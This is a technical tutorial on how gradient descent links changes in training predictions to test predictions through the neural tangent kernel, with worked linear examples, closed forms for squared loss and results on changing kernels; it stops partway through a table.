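# Train-test coupling in gradient descent: how changes in training predictions determine test predictions

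## Why do training and test predictions move together?

When a model learns by gradient descent, train-test coupling is the relation between changes in its predictions on the training examples and changes in its predictions on examples it has never seen. Each step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the training examples. The unseen examples don't affect any step, but the predictions on them still change because the model computes every prediction from the same parameters.

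*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the matrix that measures how strongly a gradient step on one example changes the prediction on another. The term "train-test coupling" comes from *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026), which uses it for a theorem about training with the squared loss.

### One update, several predictions

Suppose we fit a straight line f(x) = a + bx to one training example, x = 1 with label 2. We start with a = b = 0, so the model predicts 0 everywhere. The loss is half the squared residual, where the residual is the prediction minus the label. The residual is −2, and the derivatives of the prediction at x = 1 with respect to a and b are both 1, so the gradient of the loss is (−2, −2). One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a and b to 0.2.

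The prediction at x = 1 is now 0.4, closer to the target of 2. The prediction at x = 3 also rose, from 0 to 0.8, although there was no training example there. The prediction at x = −1 did not change, and the prediction at x = −2 fell to −0.2.

The derivatives of f(x) with respect to (a, b) form the vector (1, x), which measures how sensitive the prediction at x is to each parameter. A step for the example at x = 1 moves the parameters along that example's vector, (1, 1), so the prediction at any input x changes in proportion to the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, x), which is 1 + x. This equals 2 at the training input, 4 at x = 3, 0 at x = −1 and −1 at x = −2. The prediction at x = 3 therefore moves twice as far as the training prediction, in the same direction.

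A neural network works the same way, except that its sensitivity vectors have one entry per parameter and change as the parameters change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on such effects, describes a network that learns from an image of a handwritten 4 and also shifts its prediction for a 9, but hardly shifts its prediction for a 0. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies language models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how a training step on one input changes a model's log-probabilities on another. The change is the product of the learning rate, a matrix that accounts for converting scores into probabilities, the dot products of the two inputs' gradients, and the derivative of the loss, plus an error on the order of the squared learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same idea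 to single tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

### The same calculation for a whole training set

Let S be a training set of n examples and Q a test set. Stack the model's predictions on the training examples into one vector $U_S$, and those on the test examples into another, $U_Q$. The labels of the training examples form the vector $y$. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared residuals:

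$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert U_S - y\rVert^2.$$

Some authors, Litman and Guo among them, divide this by n. That slows every motion by the same factor and changes nothing else.

The output gradient $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the training predictions. For the squared loss, $g$ is the vector of residuals, $U_S - y$. Other losses give a different $g$, but the derivation below does not depend on its form.

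The Jacobian $J_S$ is the table of all the sensitivities: one row for each training prediction, one column for each parameter, and in each cell the derivative of that prediction with respect to that parameter. $J_Q$ is the same table for the test predictions. (If the model has several outputs per input, each output gets its own row.) By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters $w$ is $J_S^\top g$, where the superscript marks the transpose. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the parameters by $-\eta J_S^\top g$ at each step. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move continuously:

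$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -J_S^\top g.$$

The speed of any prediction is its row of sensitivities times the speed of the parameters. For the training predictions this gives $dU_S/dt = J_S\,(dw/dt)$, and for the test predictions $dU_Q/dt = J_Q\,(dw/dt)$. Substituting the flow into both,

$$\frac{dU_S}{dt} = -K_{SS}\,g, \qquad \frac{dU_Q}{dt} = -K_{QS}\,g,$$

with $K_{SS} = J_S J_S^\top$ and $K_{QS} = J_Q J_S^\top$. These two matrices are blocks of the tangent kernel. Each entry is the dot product of two sensitivity vectors, exactly the quantity 1 + x of the straight-line example. $K_{SS}$ pairs training examples with one another, and $K_{QS}$ pairs each test example with each training example.

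For a single test point under the squared loss, the second equation is a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example changes the test prediction in proportion to its residual (label minus prediction) times its kernel value with the test point. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, derives this sum for the first instant of training. In a network with one very wide hidden layer, the kernel value depends on the angle between the two inputs, so a training example affects nearby test points unevenly.

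Jacot and colleagues described training in terms of predictions instead of parameters because the loss has a simpler shape that way. A network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters (it can have many separate valleys), but a loss such as the squared loss is convex in the predictions. Training then descends this convex loss, and the kernel changes the direction of descent. They also pointed out that the resulting kernel gradient, unlike the ordinary gradient, "generalizes to values x outside the dataset", which makes the kernel useful for studying test predictions. In a real network, the kernel starts out random, because the parameters do, and it changes during training. It becomes deterministic and constant only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) calls the kernel of an actual finite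 network the empirical tangent kernel to mark the difference. The two equations above use the empirical kernel at its current value.

### Why the training motion is enough

Both equations contain $g$, so we can try to eliminate it by solving the first for $g$ and substituting the result into the second. But $K_{SS}$ may have no inverse, in which case several different output gradients can produce the same training motion. A short argument shows that these gradients also produce the same test motion.

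An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. $K_{SS}$ is symmetric, so it has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Its eigenvalues are never negative, because for any vector $h$

$$h^\top K_{SS}\,h = \lVert J_S^\top h\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Under the squared loss, the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at the instantaneous rate $\lambda$. Litman and Guo note that the non-zero eigenvalues typically differ enormously, so a network fits some patterns in its labels fast and others very slowly. While an eigenvalue is zero, the network does not fit the labels along its eigenvector.

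Now suppose $h$ is such a direction, so that $K_{SS}h = 0$. The formula just given implies $\lVert J_S^\top h\rVert^2 = 0$, so $J_S^\top h = 0$. Then $K_{QS}h = J_Q J_S^\top h = 0$ for any test set. If a pattern of residuals leaves every training prediction unchanged, its contributions to the parameter update must cancel exactly, so the parameters stay the same and no test prediction changes either.

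What remains is to invert $K_{SS}$ on the other directions. The pseudoinverse $K_{SS}^{+}$ does this: it has the same eigenvectors as $K_{SS}$, replaces each non-zero eigenvalue by its reciprocal and leaves each zero at zero. The product $K_{SS}^{+}K_{SS}$ removes from $g$ the part along the zero directions and keeps the rest. Since $K_{QS}$ ignores the removed part anyway, $K_{QS}\,g = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}K_{SS}\,g$, and therefore

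$$\frac{dU_Q}{dt} = A(t)\,\frac{dU_S}{dt}, \qquad A(t) = K_{QS}(t)\,K_{SS}(t)^{+}.$$

The instantaneous operator $A(t)$ converts the rates of change of the training predictions into those of the test predictions, without using the loss or the labels.

Suppose the training set for the straight line at a = b = 0 contains the input x = 1 twice, with contradictory labels 2 and 0. All four entries of $K_{SS}$ equal 2, so the kernel is singular. The direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 4, and the direction (1, −1), along which the two labels disagree, has eigenvalue 0. For a test point at x = 3, $K_{QS}$ is (4, 4) and the formula gives A = (1, 1). The output gradient is (−2, 0), both training predictions rise at speed 4, and the test prediction rises at speed 8, the sum of the two. If both labels had been 1, the output gradient would have been (−1, −1) and all three speeds would have been unchanged.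 The disagreement between the labels therefore affects neither the training predictions nor the test prediction.

The derivation requires only that the model's outputs are differentiable in the parameters, that the loss is differentiable in the outputs, and that the parameters follow the gradient of the training loss alone, without additions such as momentum. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) obtains the same pair of equations for any loss with continuous second derivatives. Because the derivation assumes nothing about the network's width or how far its parameters move, the instantaneous relation holds exactly even in a small network whose kernel changes drastically, with $A(t)$ changing along with the kernel.

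### Predictions, not errors

The operator $A(t)$ gives the movement of a test prediction, but whether that movement is an improvement depends on the correct value at the test point, which is not part of $A(t)$. In the first example, the prediction at x = 3 went from 0 to 0.8. If the correct value there is 4, the error shrank from 4 to 3.2. If it is −1, the error grew from 1 to 1.8. If it is 0.3, the prediction moved in the right direction but overshot, and the error grew from 0.3 to 0.5.

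Amir turns the last two cases into an exact condition for the squared error over a whole test distribution. The error falls if and only if the displacement of the test predictions makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gap from those predictions to their targets, and is shorter than twice the length of the gap times the cosine of that angle. The size of the displacement alone doesn't determine whether the error falls. If the residual is 1, a displacement of size 1 toward the target reduces it to zero, while the same displacement away from the target doubles it. Under gradient flow the training loss can never rise, because its rate of change is $-\lVert J_S^\top g\rVert^2$, but the expected loss on fresh data can.

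### From an instant to a whole run

Usually what one wants is the relation between total changes. Call the change in $U_S$ between two times s and T the training displacement, and the change in $U_Q$ the test displacement. Adding up the instantaneous relation gives

$$U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = \int_s^T A(t)\,\frac{dU_S}{dt}\,dt.$$

If $A(t)$ is constant during training, it comes out of the integral, and one matrix maps the training displacement to the test displacement. If $A(t)$ changes, the test displacement depends on when the training predictions change as well as on their total change. Suppose there is one training point and one test point, and $A$ is 1 in the first half of a run and 3 in the second. If the training prediction rises by 1 in each half, the test prediction rises by 1 + 3 = 4. If the training prediction instead rises by 1.5 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, the test prediction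 rises by only 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, although the training prediction rises by 2 in both cases.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) restates Domingos's theorem that, under gradient flow, the change in any prediction is a sum of training residuals weighted by the tangent kernel and integrated along the parameters' path. The residuals change during the run, so they have to stay inside the integral, and the formula requires the whole history of the run rather than the total change in training predictions.

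The classical case, in which the kernel is constant, covers every model that is linear in its parameters, including the straight line. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) gives linear regression, fixed-kernel methods, and neural networks in the tangent-kernel regime as examples. For networks whose kernel changes, Litman and Guo proved that the squared loss still allows an exact operator over any stretch of training, computed from the kernels along that particular run. Unlike the operator for a constant kernel, this one may not apply to other runs. In the numerical example, the first route has the operator 4/2 = 2 and the second has 3/2 = 1.5, and each is exact for its own run but wrong for the other.

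## Why is the operator fixed when the model is linear in its parameters?

In a model that is linear in its parameters, the operator A(t) cannot change during training, so the total change in training predictions determines the change in test predictions.

A model is linear in its parameters if each prediction is a weighted sum of quantities that depend only on the input, with the parameters as the weights. The line a + bx and the curve a + bx + cx² are both linear in this sense. The quantities 1, x and x² are also the sensitivities of the prediction to a, b and c. They don't depend on the parameters, so the Jacobians $J_S$ and $J_Q$ are constant, and so are $K_{SS}$ and $K_{QS}$.

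A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but it has a linear stand-in. Lee and colleagues replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters $w_0$:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + j(x)\,(w - w_0),$$

where $j(x)$ is the row of sensitivities at $w_0$. This linearised network can still be a complicated function of x. Everything below holds exactly for it. It holds for the original network only as far as the two stay close, which depends mainly on the network's width and scaling.

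### One matrix for the whole run

With constant kernels, we can integrate the two equations for the speeds of the predictions directly. Let $h$ be the integral of the output gradient $g$ from time s to time T. Then

$$U_S(T) - U_S(s) = -K_{SS}\,h, \qquad U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = -K_{QS}\,h.$$

As with $g$ earlier, $K_{QS}h = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}K_{SS}h$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

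$$U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = A\,\bigl(U_S(T) - U_S(s)\bigr), \qquad A = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}.$$

The same matrix A applies to every pair of times s and T. The derivation assumes nothing about the loss except that it has a gradient, so changing the loss changes $h$, and hence the training displacement, but not A.

When the model is a straight line, A is ordinary extrapolation. Suppose the training inputs are x = 1 and x = 2 and the test input is x = 3. Then $K_{SS}$ has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), $K_{QS}$ is (4, 7), and the formula gives A = (−1, 2). These are the extrapolation weights because the difference between the starting line and the final line is itself a straight line, and a line's value at 3 is always twice its value at 2 minus its value at 1. Two points determine a line, so any training procedure would give the same A.

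With fewer training points than parameters, many parameter changes produce the same training displacement, but gradient flow can produce only one of them. It moves the parameters at the rate $-J_S^\top g$, so the total parameter displacement is a linear combination of the training points' sensitivity vectors. The only displacement of this form that produces a given training displacement is $J_S^{+}(U_S(T) - U_S(s))$. Multiplying it by $J_Q$ gives the test displacement, so the operator that maps training displacement to test displacement is $J_Q J_S^{+} = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}$.

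Geometrically, each row of A holds the coefficients of the combination of training vectors that comes closest to the test point's vector. If several sets of coefficients tie, the row holds the smallest. The rest of the test point's vector is at right angles to every training vector. The parameters never move in that direction, so this part has no effect on the displacement.

### A model with three parameters and two training points

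Consider a model whose prediction is the dot product of three parameters with a vector that describes the input. The training points have the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the test point has (1.5, 0, 0). Taking dot products,

$$K_{SS} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{QS} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{SS}^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

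and therefore A = (1, −0.5). The test prediction rises by the rise of the first training prediction minus half the rise of the second.

We can check this with the logistic loss, which is $\log(1+e^{-u})$ for a positive example with prediction $u$ and $\log(1+e^{u})$ for a negative one. Suppose the first training point is positive, the second is negative, and all parameters start at zero. By symmetry, the training predictions are always $c$ and $-c$ for some number $c$. The flow gives $dc/dt = 1/(1+e^{c})$, so $c$ grows without bound, but ever more slowly. At time 10 the training predictions are 2.18 and −2.18. The operator gives a test prediction of 2.18 + 0.5 × 2.18 = 3.27, and integrating $dU_Q/dt = -K_{QS}\,g$ directly gives the same number. The loss has no minimum at finite predictions, so there is no final fit, but the relation between training and test displacement holds at every moment.

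For classifiers, the relation connects the raw scores (logits), not the probabilities computed from them. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, as part of the loss. A model that ends in a softmax isn't linear in its parameters, even if its scores are.

They also prove a formula for the end of training under a general loss, which takes two steps to compute. The first step finds the final training predictions, which depend on the loss. For cross-entropy with a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters, this means solving a nonlinear equation. The second step multiplies the change in training predictions by $K_{QS}K_{SS}^{-1}$, which does not depend on the loss, to get the change in the test prediction.

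### What the squared loss adds

Under a general loss, we know how the test displacement follows from the training displacement, but we still have to find the training displacement, usually by running the training. The squared loss removes this step. Its output gradient is the residual $U_S - y$, so with a constant kernel the residual obeys a linear equation:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(U_S - y) = -K_{SS}\,(U_S - y), \qquad U_S(t) - y = e^{-K_{SS}t}\,\bigl(U_S(0) - y\bigr).$$

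The matrix exponential $e^{-K_{SS}t}$ has the same eigenvectors as $K_{SS}$, and for an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $K_{SS}$ it has the eigenvalue $e^{-\lambda t}$. Subtracting the starting predictions gives the training displacement, and multiplying by A gives the test prediction:

$$U_Q(t) = U_Q(0) + A\,\bigl(I - e^{-K_{SS}t}\bigr)\bigl(y - U_S(0)\bigr).$$

Lee and colleagues give this solution for linearised networks, and *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* states it for any fixed kernel, including those with infinitely many parameters. Litman and Guo derive the fixed operator as a special case of their general theorem. In a linear model, the factor $I - e^{-K_{SS}t}$ appears in both the training and the test displacement, so it cancels and A doesn't depend on the length of the run.

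The formula gives the predictions at any time without training the model. Neural Tangents, a software library for tangent kernels, implements this in the function *neural_tangents.predict.gradient_descent_mse*. The function takes the two kernel blocks, the labels and the initial predictions, and returns the training and test predictions at any requested time. The first call is slow because the function computes the eigenvectors of the training kernel, which it then stores for later calls.

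Now let the three-parameter model start at zero and train on the labels y = (1, 0) under the squared loss. The kernel has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. The label vector is half of one plus half of the other, so

$$U_S(t) = \tfrac12\,(1 - e^{-3t})\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\,(1 - e^{-t})\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The test prediction is the first entry minus half the second.

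| Time | Fitted share, eigenvalue 3 | Fitted share, eigenvalue 1 | Training prediction 1 | Training prediction 2 | Test prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.221 | 0.374 | 0.153 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.393 | 0.585 | 0.192 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.632 | 0.791 | 0.159 | 0.712 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.963 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

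The second training prediction starts at its correct value of 0, rises to about 0.19, and then falls back toward 0 as training corrects the error. The two training vectors share their middle entry, so fitting the first point also raises the second prediction.

### How each label enters the test prediction

If the model starts at zero, its test prediction at time t is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights are the entries of $A(I - e^{-K_{SS}t})$. In the example, the weights are 0.712 and −0.237 at time 1, and they approach 1 and −0.5, the entries of A, as training continues.

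We can therefore calculate the effect of changing a label without retraining. If the second label were 0.2 instead of 0, the final test prediction would be 0.9 instead of 1, because 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. If training had stopped at time 1, the prediction would have dropped by only about 0.047.

The second label affects the test prediction even though the kernel value between the second training point and the test point is zero. A gradient step on the second point alone leaves the test prediction unchanged. But a higher second label pushes the parameters further along (0, 1, 1), which also raises the first training prediction. The first point then pushes the parameters less along (1, 1, 0), and only that push raises the test prediction. Near the start of training, the second label's weight is roughly −0.75t², while the first label's weight is roughly 1.5t. The second label's influence appears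 later because it acts through the first training point.

The entries of $K_{QS}$ describe each training example's influence only at the first instant of training, so they are a poor guide to its influence over a whole run. Over longer times, the factor $K_{SS}^{+}$ corrects for the overlap between training examples and can even reverse the sign of an example's influence.

### The filter on each eigenvector

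Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the model has fitted the fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of the initial gap by time $t$. This function is the filter of gradient flow. It rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half at about $t = 0.69/\lambda$, so doubling the eigenvalue halves that time. If $\lambda = 0$, the filter stays at 0.

Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, derives the corresponding result for ordinary linear regression by following the parameters instead of the predictions. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the parameter error along an eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The covariance matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $K_{SS}$, and for small steps the factor after $n$ steps, $(1 - \eta\lambda)^n$, is close to $e^{-\eta\lambda n}$.

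The filter also limits how much the pseudoinverse can amplify training displacements early in training. If $K_{SS}$ has a tiny eigenvalue $\lambda$, A multiplies the training displacement along that eigenvector by up to $1/\lambda$ times the corresponding part of $K_{QS}$. But that displacement contains the factor $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is roughly $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small. Multiplying this factor by $1/\lambda$ gives about $t$, however small $\lambda$ is.

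The straight-line model can also be trained on two nearly identical inputs, x = 1 and x = 1.1, with labels 1 and 1.2, and tested at x = 3. Because the training inputs are so close together, A = (−19, 20), and small differences between the training predictions have large effects on the test prediction. The eigenvalues of $K_{SS}$ are about 4.21 and 0.0024. Starting from zero, the model has by time 10 fitted almost all of the labels' component along the first eigenvector and only 2.3% of their component along the second. Its training predictions are then 1.07 and 1.13, each within 0.075 of its label. Its test prediction is 2.24 and will eventually reach 5. Judging by the training loss alone, the run looks nearly over at time 10, but more than half of the change in the test prediction is still to come.

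Whether those late movements improve the test prediction depends on how much of the small difference between the labels is noise, which is why early stopping can help.

### The end of training is kernel regression without a ridge penalty

As t grows, the filter goes to 1 on every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. If $K_{SS}$ is invertible, the training predictions converge to the labels and the test prediction converges to

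$$U_Q(\infty) = U_Q(0) + A\,\bigl(y - U_S(0)\bigr).$$

If the initial predictions are all zero, this reduces to $K_{QS}K_{SS}^{-1}y$. Statisticians call this kernel regression without a ridge penalty, because the prediction depends on the inputs only through kernel values and nothing discourages the model from fitting every label exactly. RBC Borealis note that this is surprising for an infinitely wide network, since we can compute its predictions without ever training or even evaluating it. The computation requires a matrix with one row for every output of every training example, which limits the method to fairly small datasets.

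If $K_{SS}$ is singular, the part of the residual in its null space never changes during training. In the earlier example of a straight line with contradictory labels at x = 1, both training predictions end at 1, leaving residuals of −1 and 1, and the prediction at x = 3 ends at 2.

The final parameters are also special. In the three-parameter model, a perfect fit requires only that the first two parameters add up to 1 and the last two add up to 0. Infinitely many parameter vectors achieve this, and they disagree about the test point:

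| Parameters | Squared length | Test prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 2/3 | 1 |

Gradient flow from zero ends at the vector in the last row, which is the shortest of all the solutions. This is because gradient flow only moves along combinations of the training vectors. Any other solution equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training vectors, so by Pythagoras it is longer. The same argument shows that gradient flow from any other start makes the smallest parameter change that fits the data. The loss doesn't favor short solutions, so this behavior comes entirely from the way gradient flow moves.

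### What the starting function leaves behind

We can rearrange the final prediction to separate the labels from the starting point:

$$U_Q(\infty) = A\,y + \bigl(U_Q(0) - A\,U_S(0)\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the initial test prediction and the value that A would assign to it from the initial training predictions. Training never removes this difference. Suppose the three-parameter model starts at (0.3, −0.3, 0.3). Its initial training predictions are zero, as before, but its initial test prediction is 0.45. The training predictions still match the table above exactly, but the test prediction ends at 1.45 instead of 1. The extra 0.45 cannot be detected from the training predictions.

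In practice the starting parameters are random, so the leftover term is too. If the three parameters start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the final test prediction has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.87, while the training predictions end at 1 and 0 every time. Lee and colleagues derive the same kind of spread for infinitely wide networks, where the initial outputs are Gaussian with mean zero. Averaging the test prediction over many random starts therefore gives the kernel regression prediction $A\,y$, and a single run differs from it by the leftover term.

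This result has a Bayesian reading. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a mean function and a kernel that specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, start from the known fact that the final prediction equals the mean of such a process after conditioning on the training labels. The initial function plays the part of the prior mean, and the formula treats every label as free of noise. The match extends to the mean but not, in general, to the spread. Lee and colleagues showed that when all the layers of a wide network train, the spread over random starts does not come from the posterior of any probabilistic model. (For a model that is linear from the outset and starts from independent standard normal parameters, like the one above,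 it does.)

Researchers can remove the leftover term. RBC Borealis describes subtracting the output of a copy with the same initial parameters from the network's output, which makes every initial prediction zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use a more general shift that lets the user choose any starting function.

### A penalty that leaves the operator alone

Suppose we add to the squared loss a penalty of $\beta/2$ times the squared distance between the parameters and their starting values. The final prediction of a linear model becomes

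$$U_Q(0) + K_{QS}\,(K_{SS} + \beta I)^{-1}\bigl(y - U_S(0)\bigr),$$

which is kernel regression with a ridge penalty. In the Gaussian-process reading, $\beta$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks trained with this penalty stay close to their linearised versions, so the formula describes them as well.

Penalizing the parameters' distance from their initial values shrinks the training displacement but leaves the operator unchanged. With $\beta = 1$ in the worked example, the training predictions end at 0.625 and 0.125, well short of the labels, and the test prediction ends at 0.5625, which is 0.625 − 0.5 × 0.125. The penalty pulls the parameters back toward their starting point, so their displacement remains a combination of the training vectors, which is all the coupling formula requires. Ordinary weight decay pulls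 the parameters toward zero instead, so it lacks this property unless they start at zero.

Ridge regression and early-stopped gradient flow give similar predictions because their filters are similar. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, ridge regression with penalty $\beta$ fits the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ of the target, and gradient flow stopped at time $t$ fits the fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) matched the two by setting $t = 1/\beta$. They proved that the risk (expected squared error) of gradient flow is then at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, at every time and with no assumptions on the input features.

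### How much constancy the formula needs

A constant kernel is sufficient but not necessary for a fixed operator. If every entry of the tangent kernel grows by the same factor during training, that factor cancels between $K_{QS}$ and $K_{SS}^{+}$, so A doesn't change. Predictions then move faster along the same paths.

A constant training kernel $K_{SS}$, however, isn't enough to keep the operator fixed, because $K_{QS}$ can still change. Suppose that in the worked example $K_{QS}$ switches from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5) at time 1, while $K_{SS}$ stays the same. The operator then switches from (1, −0.5) to (−0.5, 1). The training predictions go through the same values as before, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the test prediction ends at 0.448 instead of 1. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* gives a closed form for the training predictions even when $K_{SS}$ changes, with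 the time average of $K_{SS}$ in the exponential, provided that the values of $K_{SS}$ at different times commute (multiplying any two of them gives the same result in either order). This closed form covers only the training predictions, so it doesn't determine the test predictions when $K_{QS}$ can change.

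## Does an exact operator survive when the kernel changes?

The operator A(t) does not change when every entry of the kernel grows by the same factor, as happens in some small networks. One example is the network f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, trained on the input x = 1 and tested on x = 2. Its sensitivity vector at x is (bx, ax), so $K_{SS} = a^2 + b^2$ and $K_{QS} = 2(a^2 + b^2)$. If both parameters start at 0.1 and the label is 1, training raises both to 1 and the kernel grows a hundredfold, while A(t) stays at 2.

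That network is linear in x, so its prediction at 2 is twice its prediction at 1 under any training method. A less trivial case is f(x) = a²x₁ + b²x₂, with training input (1, 1) and test input (1, 0). Here the training prediction a² + b² alone does not determine the test prediction a². But gradient flow multiplies a and b by the same factor, so A(t) = a²/(a² + b²) stays constant. Starting from a² = 0.01 and b² = 0.03, it is 1/4 throughout training. With the label 2, the training prediction rises by 1.96 and the test prediction by 0.49, while the kernel grows fiftyfold.

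Litman and Guo state the general condition. If a single matrix A satisfies $K_{QS}(t) = A\,K_{SS}(t)$ throughout the window, then

$$U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = -\int_s^T K_{QS}\,g\,dt = -A\int_s^T K_{SS}\,g\,dt = A\,\bigl(U_S(T) - U_S(s)\bigr),$$

for any differentiable loss. The condition is slightly weaker than a constant A(t). Where $K_{SS}(t)$ has zero eigenvalues, the pseudoinverse sets A(t) to zero along them, so A(t) can change merely because those directions change.

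They also bound the error when the condition fails. For any fixed matrix A, let $\Delta(t) = K_{QS}(t) - A\,K_{SS}(t)$ be the mismatch at time t. Then

$$\bigl\lVert U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) - A\,(U_S(T) - U_S(s))\bigr\rVert^2 \le \Bigl\lVert \int_s^T \Delta\,K_{SS}^{+}\,\Delta^\top dt \Bigr\rVert\,\bigl(L(s) - L(T)\bigr),$$

where L(s) − L(T) is the fall in training loss and the norm of the integral is its largest eigenvalue. The bound can be very loose, because it keeps adding up mismatch after the predictions have stopped moving. In the earlier example where $K_{QS}$ switches from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5) at time 1, the integrand is 4.5 at every moment after the switch, so the bound grows forever. The true error of the initial operator levels off at 0.55.

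### Kernels that commute

In the switching example $K_{SS}$ stays constant. If it instead changes, but its values at different times commute, they share one set of eigenvectors $v_i$ and only the eigenvalues $\lambda_i(t)$ vary. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* gives a closed form for this case, in which the residual along $v_i$ is multiplied by $e^{-\Lambda_i(t)}$, where $\Lambda_i(t)$ is the integral of $\lambda_i$ from the start of the window to time $t$.

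If we also know $K_{QS}(t)$, we can get the test displacement. Along $v_i$, the training predictions move at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i(t)\,e^{-\Lambda_i(t)}$, and the instantaneous operator converts each bit of that movement. Dividing the total test movement by the total training movement gives

$$A(s,T)\,v_i = \frac{\int_s^T \bigl(A(t)\,v_i\bigr)\,\lambda_i(t)\,e^{-\Lambda_i(t)}\,dt}{1 - e^{-\Lambda_i(T)}}.$$

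For each eigenvector, the window operator A(s,T) is therefore an average of the instantaneous operators, weighted by how much of the change in training predictions happens at each moment.

We can check this on the switching example. The operator goes from (1, −0.5) to (−0.5, 1) at time 1. Along (1, 1), both operators give 0.5, so their average does too. Along (1, −1), they give 1.5 and −1.5. The eigenvalue there is 1, so 63.2% of the movement comes before the switch and 36.8% after it, and the average is 1.5 × (0.632 − 0.368) = 0.396. The matrix that gives 0.5 along (1, 1) and 0.396 along (1, −1) is (0.448, 0.052). Applied to the training displacement (1, 0), it gives 0.448, the test prediction we found earlier by following the run.

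Commuting is a strong condition. It always holds with a single training output, because $K_{SS}$ is then a scalar, and it also holds if $K_{SS}$ only grows or shrinks by a common factor. But feature learning usually changes the eigenvectors of $K_{SS}$ too, and then the order in which the kernels act matters. Fitting one pattern of residuals under an early kernel changes which patterns remain for a later kernel to act on, and averaging over separate eigenvectors cannot account for that.

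### What could go wrong in general

With one training output, a window operator exists trivially because we can divide the test displacement by the training displacement, as in the earlier example with the operators 2 and 1.5.

With several training outputs, we can no longer divide, so we want a matrix that we can calculate from the kernels alone. Such a matrix might not exist. Some pattern of output gradients might push the training predictions away from where they started and later bring them back. If the kernel changed in between, the test predictions might not return to where they started. The total training displacement would then be zero and the test displacement non-zero, and no matrix maps zero to a non-zero vector.

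Litman and Guo proved that the squared loss rules out such round trips, however much the kernel changes.

### The run as a linear equation

Take a finished run and suppose that we have recorded $K_{SS}(t)$ and $K_{QS}(t)$ at every moment from s to T. The predictions determine the output gradient g, so g changes at a rate equal to the loss's curvature times the speed of the predictions. Let B be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the training predictions. Then

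$$\frac{dg}{dt} = B\,\frac{dU_S}{dt} = -B\,K_{SS}(t)\,g.$$

During training this equation is nonlinear, because the kernel depends on the parameters, which depend on g. But once we have recorded $K_{SS}(t)$, it is a known function of time and the equation is linear in g. The solution is g(t) = P(t,s) g(s), where the propagator P(t,s) is a matrix that carries the output gradient from time s to time t. The propagator starts as the identity, P(s,s) = I, and obeys the same equation as g. We can picture it as a long product of factors $I - \delta\,B\,K_{SS}$, one for each short interval of length δ, multiplied in the order in which the intervals occurred, which matters when the kernels don't commute.

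Putting g(t) = P(t,s) g(s) into the equations for the speeds of the predictions and integrating gives

$$U_S(T) - U_S(s) = -D\,g(s), \qquad U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) = -G\,g(s).$$

| Matrix | Definition | What it converts |
|---|---|---|
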